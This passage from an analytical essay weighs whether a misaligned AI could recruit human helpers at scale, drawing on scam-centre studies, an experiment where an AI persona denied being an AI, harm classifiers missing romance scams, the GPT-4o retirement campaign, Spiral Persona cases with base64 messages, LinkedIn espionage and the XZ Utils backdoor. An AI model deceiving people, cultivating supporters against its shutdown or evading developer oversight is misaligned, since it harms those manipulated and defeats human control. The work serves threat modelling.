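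Talking to victims takes most of the labour. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and friendly talk. The other 13% handled everything else, including management, the final request and the laundering. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division. Dividing the work between groups of staff does seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

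If software did all the talking at no cost, the division could defraud as many people as before with 13% of its staff. To defraud more, it would soon need more people for the remaining work. Even if it retrained every chat worker to do that work, it could handle at most 1 ÷ 0.13, or about 7.7, times as many victims, assuming that the senior staff were already fully occupied.

Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep making the request for money, because insiders considered it too important to leave to a machine. A mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. But this reflects what criminals would risk, and nobody has measured whether a model could make the request successfully. An AI running its own campaign would have no senior specialists to hand the victim to, so it would have to ask for the money itself.

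The industry is also evidence against the premise that human persuaders are scarce. INTERPOL (2026) puts the number of people involved in scam centres worldwide in the hundreds of thousands. If 200,000 people worked in them, 87% of those handled conversations, and each kept up 30 relationships, about five million false relationships would be running at once. The true number could be much lower, since many centres run other kinds of fraud, but parallel conversations on this scale do not require AI. They have required trafficking and violence, though, and police can raid the buildings where this happens and survivors can testify. Many separate groups also run these relationships, whereas instances of one model could all serve the same aim.

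### Workers who write with AI

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or used it to polish their drafts or translate them into languages they did not speak. Under 35% described experiments with more automation, such as having a model vary the opening messages or draft replies to several victims at once. Nobody reported that AI ran the weeks of friendly talk, or a whole scam, without a human.

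Reports from OpenAI fit this account. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the groups OpenAI had banned as adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the most automated case, in which a group that very likely worked from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who clicked, and human workers and automated replies continued the conversation on Telegram. A "mentor", who wrote with ChatGPT's help, then pressed each man to make larger and larger payments for supposed tasks.

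That scam promised dates and prizes rather than investments, but the division of labour was similar, with separate departments for finding targets, talking to them and supervising. The group also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to write daily reports on each target. Judging from its messages, it appears to have dealt with hundreds of people at a time, though OpenAI could not verify that figure. A division of 260 chat workers with 30 relationships each would have nearly 8,000 in total.

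In July 2026 OpenAI described another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT for personas, translation and messages to victims. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights and meals included, and kept records of its workers' debts and fines. The recruiting suggests that the network had not replaced its workers with AI.

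Police and UN agencies make stronger claims about automation. INTERPOL's announcement says AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns, though this doesn't show that most groups work this way. It also says fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, but that may be because richer and better-run groups adopt AI sooner. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has documented the use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. Yet the compounds still draw workers from far away. NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific*, on the same UNODC report, says investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in them.

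So AI mostly helps the workers write and translate, and has not replaced them. But this evidence could miss a fully automated operation, because there would be no workers for researchers to interview, and OpenAI would have no logs if the operation ran its own copy of an openly available model.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle, because forced labour is still cheaper than paying for a model. A rough calculation makes this believable. Suppose an AI sends each target 50 messages of 20 words a day and rereads 3,000 tokens of notes and recent messages before each one. At the prices assumed earlier, the writing costs two cents a day and the rereading costs 45. Replacing a worker who has 30 targets would cost about $14 a day, or over $400 a month. A group that holds its workers captive may well spend less than that on each of them. But model prices are falling,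 and developers often give discounts for rereading the same text.

A misaligned AI would still face the cost of rereading, though the comparison with forced labour doesn't apply to it. At 47 cents a day, a two-month relationship costs about $28. The $50,000 that would buy a million short chats would buy only about 1,800 such relationships. An AI that builds long relationships therefore has to talk to far fewer people or find far more computing power.

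### Seven days with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the friendly talk as well as a person. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly from one university's community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten of the others dropped out, which left 22. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers described the study as one about how people form relationships online. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with instructions to deny being an AI. Both kept to platonic conversation and followed similar plans for building trust.

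Afterwards, participants gave the AI higher scores for emotional trust (p = 0.004), connection (p = 0.020) and overall trust (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

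Participants sent 70–80% of all their messages to the AI. Several called it a good listener, and one found talking to it "almost addictive". It was always free to answer, and it restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners, who were university employees, had no competing work to keep them from replying. A scam worker with dozens of targets has less attention for each one as the number grows, while adding instances of an AI takes nothing away from its existing conversations. However, a scam worker has months of practice that the university employees lacked.

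On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). The paper reports this difference as significant but gives no test of it. Because every participant dealt with both partners, the difference falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four people who did what the human asked also did what the AI asked. In that case McNemar's exact test, a standard method for paired answers, gives p = 0.03. If three of the four did, it gives 0.07, and if none did, 0.18.

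The human partners and the AI also recommended different apps. The humans offered a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, so part of the gap may be due to one offer being more appealing. If the ten dropouts count as refusals, the rates fall to 31% and 13%.

The study, with 22 people, is enough to show that a model can win as much trust in a week as a briefly trained person, and probably more. It can't give a conversion rate for strangers. The researchers had instructed participants to keep talking, so the study leaves out the first days, when many real targets stop replying. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so participants had a university's assurance that they were safe. Gressel and colleagues also point out that installing a free app is a much smaller favour than sending money.

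### Keeping up a persona for months

In a long relationship, a persona has to remember what it has said about itself and what the other person has told it. A language model has no record of earlier sessions unless software supplies one. Each day the agent in the experiment received its persona's life history, a plan for the day, summaries of the earlier days and the 20 most recent messages. It still forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted its excuse that it had a bad memory.

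Some participants suspected an AI, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them found reasons to dismiss the suspicion. One asked her partner outright whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. Asking directly also failed in a separate test. Gressel and colleagues gave a human persona to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. The models kept up the pretence in all 300 answers.

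When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, with people reinterpreting oddities they had explained away. But the oddities must have been there, and participants connected them as soon as someone gave them a reason to. A bank clerk or relative who raises the possibility might have the same effect, even after weeks.

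A week is also too short to show how long a persona lasts. The 22 participants spent a combined 154 days with the AI. Even if none of them had seen through it, the risk of exposure could be as high as about 2% a day. At that rate, 87% of personas would last a week but only 30% would last two months. The daily risk might fall as trust grows, or rise as the record of past claims gets longer.

Human teams have trouble with consistency too, because several workers may write as one persona and a specialist takes over at the end. They rely on scripts and background stories. One survivor said her persona worked in an industry that most men would not ask about in detail. An AI that searched its full records before each reply could be more consistent than tired workers. It would also be more vulnerable to mistakes in those records, because a wrong summary would mislead it in every later message.

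A model can keep the same identity throughout a relationship but still lose track of its aim, becoming a pleasant companion that never makes its request. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two models in 15,678 dialogues. Chat software usually discards a model's private reasoning after each reply, so the model has to work out its plan again from the visible messages. The researchers preserved this reasoning between turns by running the dialogues through the interface that models use to operate tools.

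Both models then did better at all four tasks. The average donation they obtained out of a $2 payment rose from 68 to 76 cents for one model and from 67 to 69 cents for the other. In price negotiations, the researchers scored the buyer 0 for a price halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 for the buyer's own target. The average scores rose from 0.51 to 0.73 and from 0.38 to 0.51. In one scenario, the models invited someone on a weekend trip and were refused. With its reasoning preserved, one model got a concrete plan for a later trip in 13 of 15 dialogues, compared with 6 of 15 without it.

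These results suggest that a simple software change can help a model keep pursuing an aim after a setback. However, the dialogues were short, and other AI models played the human side, which may give in more easily than a real stranger. No published experiment has followed one persona with one hidden aim through months of conversation with real people.

Long friendly conversations can go on for weeks without containing anything to report, which gives the persuader an advantage that short appeals lack. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days, through three tools that developers use to screen text for harm. One tool caught 98% of tax scams, in which the caller makes threats, but none of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting dialogues. The tool that raised the most alarms flagged 19% of the dialogues, each time because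 of an innocent remark.

OpenAI caught the scam networks by investigating accounts rather than screening single messages. One investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, and in another, a few users had given their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. An AI would be less careless, and if it ran on its own hardware, it would leave no logs with a developer. But it would still need accounts on the platforms where people talk, and one victim's complaint could expose its other conversations.

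### Accounts, faces and the way out for money

Accounts cost more than the conversations themselves. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities used to set up dating and social media profiles often cost $70 to $100 each. If a profile lasts for 20 conversations, as in the invented example about election swarms, that comes to $3.50 to $5 per conversation, about as much as Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid to get one person to chat with their political bot. Groups can save on accounts by moving promising targets to private messaging apps, which also takes the conversation away from the platform's safeguards.

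A fake trading site is cheap by comparison. One worker had heard that a copy cost a little over $200, and any number of victims can use it.

Video calls used to be a good test of whether a persona was real, but they have become a weaker one. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders described the use of AI-made faces or voices, typically in short calls meant to prove that the persona was real. One worker said that his all-male team made its calls from a single laptop with face-swapping software, so they could all use one persona with many victims. UN News (2026) also reports that scam networks in the region use deepfakes and voice cloning. Software still can't meet a target in person, so whoever runs the persona has to make excuses for months. A target who insists on meeting is probably lost unless the AI can hire somebody to turn up, and that person would then know what the persona looks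 like in person and who paid for the visit.

Moving the money is harder still. Herley pointed out that thieves who steal bank passwords are limited by the supply of money mules who pass the funds on. US rules guarantee the customer a refund, so when the bank cancels the transfer, the mule bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley (2011) conclude in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that such thieves are really stealing from the mules' accounts, not the customers'.

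Romance-investment scams partly get around the shortage of mules because the victims send the money themselves, usually as cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. This may be one reason the groups put so much labour into conversation, since victims who trust them send payments that are large and hard to reverse.

The groups still have to launder the proceeds so they can spend the money without revealing who they are. They do this through chains of transactions, and senior staff keep control of the work. INTERPOL describes growing cooperation with specialized laundering groups, and NDTV's account of the UNODC report compares the networks to corporate franchises that offer laundering among their services. INTERPOL also runs a mechanism for stopping payments, which its new task force plans to use against scam centres. Adding more conversations does not speed up laundering, and larger flows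 of money give investigators more to trace.

An AI could also try to recruit mules through conversation. Many mules don't know they are helping a thief, so finding them is another search through a large population for people who will say yes, and parallel conversations would help with it. But a mule who has passed on stolen money learns that it was stolen when the bank takes it back, and then has a strong reason to go to the police. Nearly all used mules could therefore end up reporting, and an AI that relied on them would constantly need new ones.

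The AI could avoid some of this by paying for servers in cryptocurrency, at companies that accept it, instead of converting it to cash. It could also ask its helpers to rent the servers. Each helper would then have a monthly bill and an account in their own name, and would have to keep believing in the persona for as long as the AI needed the server.

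## People who took up a chatbot's cause: GPT-4o

Scammers and election campaigns spend much of their effort getting strangers to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't need to, because hundreds of millions of people opened ChatGPT every week of their own accord. Some of them later campaigned, unpaid, to stop OpenAI from retiring the model, and others posted manifestos it had written about its own awakening. This is probably the closest any AI has come to having a following, although nobody has shown that GPT-4o was trying to get one.

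### The model that OpenAI removed twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. An update in April 2025 made it notorious for flattery. The updated model also encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April, finished the next day, and started withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

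Nobody had planned this. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it. A model can therefore become more ingratiating to millions of people at once without having any aim of its own, because people reward it for pleasing them.

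On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai also linked complaints about losing the choice of model to talk of users' rights, which suggests that some people objected to losing that choice as much as to losing a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent the many users who said nothing. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

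The second removal lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use it through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. API access ended in February for only one version, which many campaigners preferred, although some reports said it would end for the whole model. Digital Matters' blog post *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when all API access ends.

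### A campaign that was louder when it lost

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The campaign's only success came in August, when OpenAI gave way, but posting peaked around the final retirement in February. The number of posts therefore does not explain the different outcomes.

The number of customers affected is probably a better explanation. GPT-4o had been the default model until the day it disappeared in August, and OpenAI said it brought the model back because some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. By January the company had made its newer models warmer, and most people had switched. Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in one petition they objected that free users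 could not select GPT-4o at all and that ChatGPT had been switching other users to GPT-5. But even if real demand was several times higher, OpenAI had much less to lose than in August.

Supporters tried a range of tactics. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). Far fewer people took part as the request became more demanding or more specialized:

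| What people did | How many |
|---|---|
| Signed a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 23,930 |
| Posted under #keep4o | 6,270 accounts |
| Signed a petition to release the model's weights | 472 |
| Joined a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters | just over 30 |

About one person attended the vigil for every 700 who signed the main petition. Most signers presumably lived too far from San Francisco to come, but a misaligned AI that needed people in a particular place would have the same problem.

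The least popular petition asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. This was the most consequential request, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model, and no company could retire it again or read all its conversations. A misaligned AI would have good reason to want that. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation made the same demand, and added that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the model. ITHome reported that OpenAI had not replied by October.

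The campaigners' reasons do not suggest that the model had persuaded them to campaign. Among the posts that gave a reason, Wu found that 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that no other model was an equal replacement. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the posts and its accuracy has not been fully checked. Customers of many products give similar reasons when a company withdraws something they like. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. This could happen even if the model never asked anyone for help.

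### The same persona in many conversations

A stranger group of supporters had appeared before the August protests. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post by Adele Lopez (2025) on the forum LessWrong, described Reddit users whose chatbots had taken on personas that claimed to be conscious. These "Spiral Personas", as Lopez called them, had different names but talked about similar subjects, above all spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness.

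The cases tended to develop in the same order. A user announced that an AI had "awakened" and introduced it on Reddit with a long manifesto. The user then posted less about earlier interests, and the AI wrote more and more of the posts. Many pairs then began a project. Some argued for AI rights, including a right to memory from one chat to the next. Others spread "seeds", which are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", which record one persona in enough detail to re-create it in another model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, published in March 2026, says that about 30% of cases reached the project stage. It does not independently confirm the earlier account, because Lopez wrote both.

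Users copied successful prompts, called seeds, from their own chats and posted them for others to use. This was a slow, accidental version of premise 4, that copies of a model can share what works. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right kind of persona, even with a newer ChatGPT model. Some users also posted manifestos in the hope that developers would train future models on them.

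The same peculiar persona can appear in thousands of separate conversations without a plan behind it. Instances of one model share their weights, so similar conversations can lead them to similar themes without any contact between them. Users who read one another's posts would add to the resemblance. Lopez also pointed to Anthropic's Claude models, which had drifted into similar spiritual talk in conversations with themselves, where there was no user to recruit. The word "parasitic" in the title refers to harm to the user and does not imply intent. Lopez considered several explanations, including a deliberate attempt at takeover, and judged it most likely that the behaviour had mostly emerged without a plan.

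### What a search of Reddit can't establish

Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In a comment below the post, Lopez reported having recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. With 500 million weekly users, 2,000 would be one in 250,000 and 20,000 would be one in 25,000. Both rates are lower than the invented one in 10,000 used earlier for a campaign of a million conversations, even though these users had many conversations each.

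If 30% of them took on a project, between 600 and 6,000 people worked for a persona without pay. The 30% figure is probably too high, because people with projects post more and are easier to find. People who believed in their persona but told nobody would not appear in the search.

It is even harder to tell whether the ideas came from the user or the model. One of Lopez's readers compared the model to a distorting mirror that enlarges a user's half-formed ideas and reflects them back. Full transcripts would show who first brought up spirals or consciousness, but Lopez found only a few. In those, the user had often started with a seed. Yet according to CivAI's account, the personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and GPT-4o needed little encouragement to produce the same themes. Both may be true, since people who post transcripts may differ from those who don't.

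The users' condition beforehand is also uncertain. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but had no comparison group of similar people who used ChatGPT without trouble. In a larger study, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

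Cases multiplied at the start of April 2025, about three weeks before the flattering update, which lasted only days. This timing rules out the popular explanation that the update caused the increase. Lopez suspected an earlier update, released on 27 March. But ChatGPT was also gaining users rapidly around then, when its new image generator became a craze, so some of the increase may reflect the larger number of users.

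### A small share of 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the only estimates that cover the whole audience. In a given week, about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so, as Platformer calculated, the percentages come to

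800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of attachment

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

The argument from numbers is most impressive here, because no human persuader has ever talked privately with a million emotionally attached listeners at the same time.

These estimates are uncertain, however. OpenAI warns that looking for such rare signs means accepting some false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 0.05% of users are really attached, and that the test finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The estimate would then be almost exactly 0.15%, and two thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms. The two groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anything, since psychosis and mania occur without chatbots.

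Showing one of these signs is also very different from being recruited. Someone may prefer ChatGPT to human company and still refuse to send money to a stranger or even sign a petition. The 23,930 signatures on the main petition equal 2% of 1.2 million, and many of the signers may never have shown signs of attachment. Someone in a manic episode may be eager to help but unable to keep to a plan for a week. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million would do a useful favour when asked, an AI would have 1,200 helpers, but no one has measured that rate.

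### Advocates that nobody recruited

GPT-4o supports the argument from numbers in one important respect. It had no known plan, and no one has shown that it was unusually persuasive, yet thousands of people defended it in public without pay, and once they got what they wanted. If a model can gain this much support by accident, a misaligned AI that deliberately asked for help, and chose whom to ask, might gain more. Lopez adds that future models may learn from accounts of the August campaign that the tactic works.

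An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving requests to bring GPT-4o back, many of them clearly written by the model itself, and CivAI quotes the employee as finding this "a bit hair raising". The messages show how easily a model can write its supporters' appeals for them, but not that GPT-4o started the campaign, because someone who uses a chatbot for all their writing would naturally use it for a complaint too. The messages may also have backfired. Wu records that in November 2025 the same employee wrote that GPT-4o was not aligned well enough and expressed hope that it would die soon.

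This was a poor result for the model's supporters, since OpenAI's staff were among the few people who could have saved it. On X alone, the supporters posted in 38 languages. Their occupations are unknown, but neither Lopez nor Wu describes anyone who used a job at OpenAI, or access to its computers, to help the model. The supporters could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI could ignore both once most of its customers had stopped using the model.

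Whether the GPT-4o case supports the argument depends on what an AI would need. The case is good evidence that mass conversation produces sympathizers. As in the petition experiments, the conversations may have worked by finding willing people, since millions of others used the same model without joining anything. The 24,000 signatures were not enough for an AI that needed to keep its developer from switching it off.

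### From sympathizers to an organized group

An AI would have to be able to rely on such people to use them for anything more than publicity. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals after GPT-4o was first removed. Some people might have lost interest anyway, but others changed their minds abruptly. One user had believed for six months that a chatbot might be conscious, but stopped finding its claims credible when a newer model from another company questioned them. An AI could not easily stop its supporters from asking a rival's chatbot for a second opinion.

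Tailoring may keep one user loyal through a private bond, but it creates a further problem in a group, whose members have to learn that thousands of others have been told the same thing. Each persona belonged to one user and often told that user they had a special role. Lopez noticed that users who had reached an insight with their own AI were upset to see others post it, and assumed that somebody had copied or leaked it.

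The supporters also posted constantly, which is how Lopez could find them. Someone who publishes manifestos about an awakened AI is a bad choice for a task that must be hidden from an employer or the police. Quieter believers would be better, but an AI would have to identify them and persuade them to stay quiet, and the risk of a leak grows with every recruit who knows the secret. The technical precautions were also weak. In one exchange that Lopez found, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The users who pasted the messages back and forth could probably no longer read them at a glance, but Lopez decoded them, which anyone can do in seconds.

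The decoded messages came closer to a plan than anything else in either account. They ruled out lethal force and set a schedule for spreading the personas, with three short posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two longer articles a week. They also listed roles for human recruits, whose first task would be to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. Lopez does not report that anyone carried this out. A language model can easily write a plan like this, and two personas that have been talking about a movement are likely to write one eventually.

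Someone or something would also have to decide what the group needed, assign the work and check that people had done it. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues that the term should also cover systems that use people as mere means to a machine's goals. Such a system would need a goal that persists across conversations, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o had one. Its supporters did not agree on a single aim either. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made demands, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, and fewer than 4% wanted a way to preserve it or run it independently. People, not the model, organized the known petitions, the vigil and the coalition.

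A misaligned AI could direct its supporters if its instances kept a shared record of who they were and what tasks they had. But inside ChatGPT, OpenAI could read that record and interrupt the work. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch emotional conversations to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. An AI whose supporters knew it only through its developer's product could lose contact with all of them in a day. To prevent that, it would have to persuade them beforehand to follow it to another service. They would then have to trust that the persona writing from a new account was the one they knew.

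## Cultivating insiders: spying through LinkedIn and pressure on a software maintainer

None of GPT-4o's known supporters had access to the computers it ran on. An AI that needed such access would have to find an insider, as intelligence services have long done. In the past decade, some of these services have searched partly on LinkedIn, a networking site where profiles usually list a person's employer and past jobs, and sometimes a security clearance.

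In December 2017 the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, accused Chinese intelligence of targeting more than 10,000 Germans, mainly through LinkedIn. *German intelligence warns of increased Chinese cyberspying* (Grieshaber, 2017) reported that the agents posed as consultants, headhunters or researchers. China denied the accusation, according to DW's *China denies it 'targets Germany's influencers'* (2017). The BfV reached that figure after nine months of research, NDTV reported, but the approaches may have been spread over a longer period.

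The British figures are similar. In 2021 MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said that fake profiles had approached at least 10,000 British people over five years, and it blamed hostile states in general, not just China. In October 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact over 20,000 people in the UK online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on 'epic' scale*. The two counts cover different periods and different sets of suspected states, so they don't show that the campaign doubled. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of parliament about two more LinkedIn profiles of supposed recruiters.

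All these figures count people contacted. The agencies have not published how many replied or helped, so the figures don't give a conversion rate. BBC's *German spy agency warns of Chinese LinkedIn espionage* describes recruitment only as a possible purpose of the German approaches. The figures do show that human organisations can approach insiders by the thousand without AI.

They could probably keep up the conversations too. Suppose one in ten of the 20,000 people in Britain replied and went on writing. If each worker handled 30 relationships, as in scam centres, 67 people could manage all 2,000. DW's *China tried to spy on German parliament* repeats a newspaper's estimate that the Chinese intelligence apparatus has more than a million employees. Outsiders can't check that number, but a service a hundredth the size could spare 67 people. An AI could do the same work for about $56,000, at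 the $28 estimated earlier for a two-month relationship. A misaligned AI has no intelligence service behind it, so it would gain more from cheap AI labour than China would.

### Dickson Yeo's consulting firm

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean known as Dickson, pleaded guilty in Washington in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he gave a talk in Beijing, and people who claimed to work for Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He later realized they were intelligence officers and kept working for them.

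In 2018 Yeo created a fake consulting company with the same name as a prominent American one and advertised jobs with it online. More than 400 people sent CVs. By his account, about 90% of them were American military or government personnel with security clearances. An advertisement like this removes the hardest conversion step, because the insiders write first and describe their own access.

Yeo also searched LinkedIn himself. The site kept suggesting new contacts, and he looked at them so often that he compared it to an addiction. His handlers told him to find out whether people were unhappy at work or short of money. He persuaded three Americans to write reports for what he called clients in Asia. They were a civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter aircraft, an Army officer at the Pentagon, and a State Department employee. Two had told him about money troubles. He paid at least two of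 the three, in amounts of roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

We don't know how many people Yeo wrote to, so we can't calculate a success rate from his three recruits either. Their work for him also fell some way short of handing over secrets. The Army officer's report, for instance, discussed how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States to ask the officer for classified information and to reveal whom he really worked for. Agents arrested Yeo before he could, and a court later sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

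Yeo could find, assess and befriend people from a distance, but he went in person to make the serious request. Other cases moved offline earlier. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with large debts, heard from a supposed headhunter on LinkedIn in February 2017. Within about two months he had flown to Shanghai twice, and his contacts had given him a phone for secret messages. He received $25,000 in all, and was later convicted and sentenced to 20 years in prison. DW describes a newspaper report that a German lawmaker's aide got €10,000 for information and then travelled to China, where his contacts put pressure on him. The details of that case come from the newspaper, not from a trial.

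### Which stages are conversation

Intelligence officers usually divide recruitment into stages. In *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, examined what AI could take over at each stage. The paper is a projection based on workshops with former intelligence officers and people from the AI industry, and it contains no experiments. It describes an AI that could handle dozens or hundreds of recruitments in parallel, with a different persona for each kind of target.

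| Stage | What an AI can do in writing | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Read profiles, advertise invented jobs | Proof that the person has the access |
| Assessing | Ask about money, grievances and ambitions | Records to check the answers against |
| Befriending | Keep up friendly contact for months | A call or a meeting |
| Asking | Make the request, often in small steps | Money, or something else the person wants |
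| Directing | Set tasks, reassure, advise on secrecy | Payment, a safe way to deliver, and a check on what arrives |

The first three stages consist mostly of reading and writing, so an AI with more instances can carry them out with more people. The last two depend increasingly on resources outside the conversation. An AI that has cryptocurrency can send it, but has more trouble finding out whether the person is genuine. An employer who learns of an approach can have an investigator take over the insider's side of the conversation, and each additional insider the AI talks to increases the chance of this happening.

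SCSP is unsure how much an AI can achieve through conversation. It describes an AI that builds rapport so well that targets see it as an understanding friend, but also claims that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. In its fictional example, set in 2028, an AI spots a disaffected government researcher and chats with him on a technical message board for only about a week before a human officer takes over and meets him, posing as a corporate recruiter. In the seven-day experiment with WhatsApp partners, participants trusted the AI more than the human, which suggests that SCSP is too pessimistic about friendly trust. But no experiment has asked anyone to break the law for a persona, so there is no experimental evidence against the officers' opinion about betrayal.

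In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, expects AI to make human contact more valuable. He argues that AI will fill the world with fabrications and make electronic messages less secure, so spies will return to old methods such as leaving material in a hidden spot for someone else to collect. If insiders also come to distrust anyone they have met only online, an AI will need go-betweens like Yeo, who can meet them in person but can also tell investigators what they know if arrested.

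An AI would have an advantage over human spies at this point because a persona with no body has no real face for a camera to match. SCSP notes that facial recognition and old online photographs can link an officer's false identity to the real one, and that cameras record the route to every meeting. But an AI persona's accounts and payments still leave records that can connect it to other targets.

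Insiders would also react differently from donors to learning that they had been dealing with an AI. SCSP warns that people who learn they risked their lives for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. It adds that rival services will probably use AI to look for vulnerable people among their own cleared staff. An employer could do the same with personnel files that an outsider would have to steal.

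### Several accounts and one tired maintainer

Instances can also work together on one person. A campaign against XZ Utils shows how, although as far as anyone knows, people ran it without AI. XZ Utils is free software that compresses data, and many Linux computers include it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it, so he decided what went into the code.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements in late 2021. In spring 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list. One, under the name Jigar Kumar, said that contributions waited too long and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Another, under the name Dennis Ens, asked whether Collin should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that he did the work unpaid. He added that Jia Tan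 might take a bigger role.

By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would let an outsider into other people's computers. In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine took about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, or proved that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation. Most people who have studied the affair believe they did, because the accounts had almost no history elsewhere and fell silent after Collin gave way.

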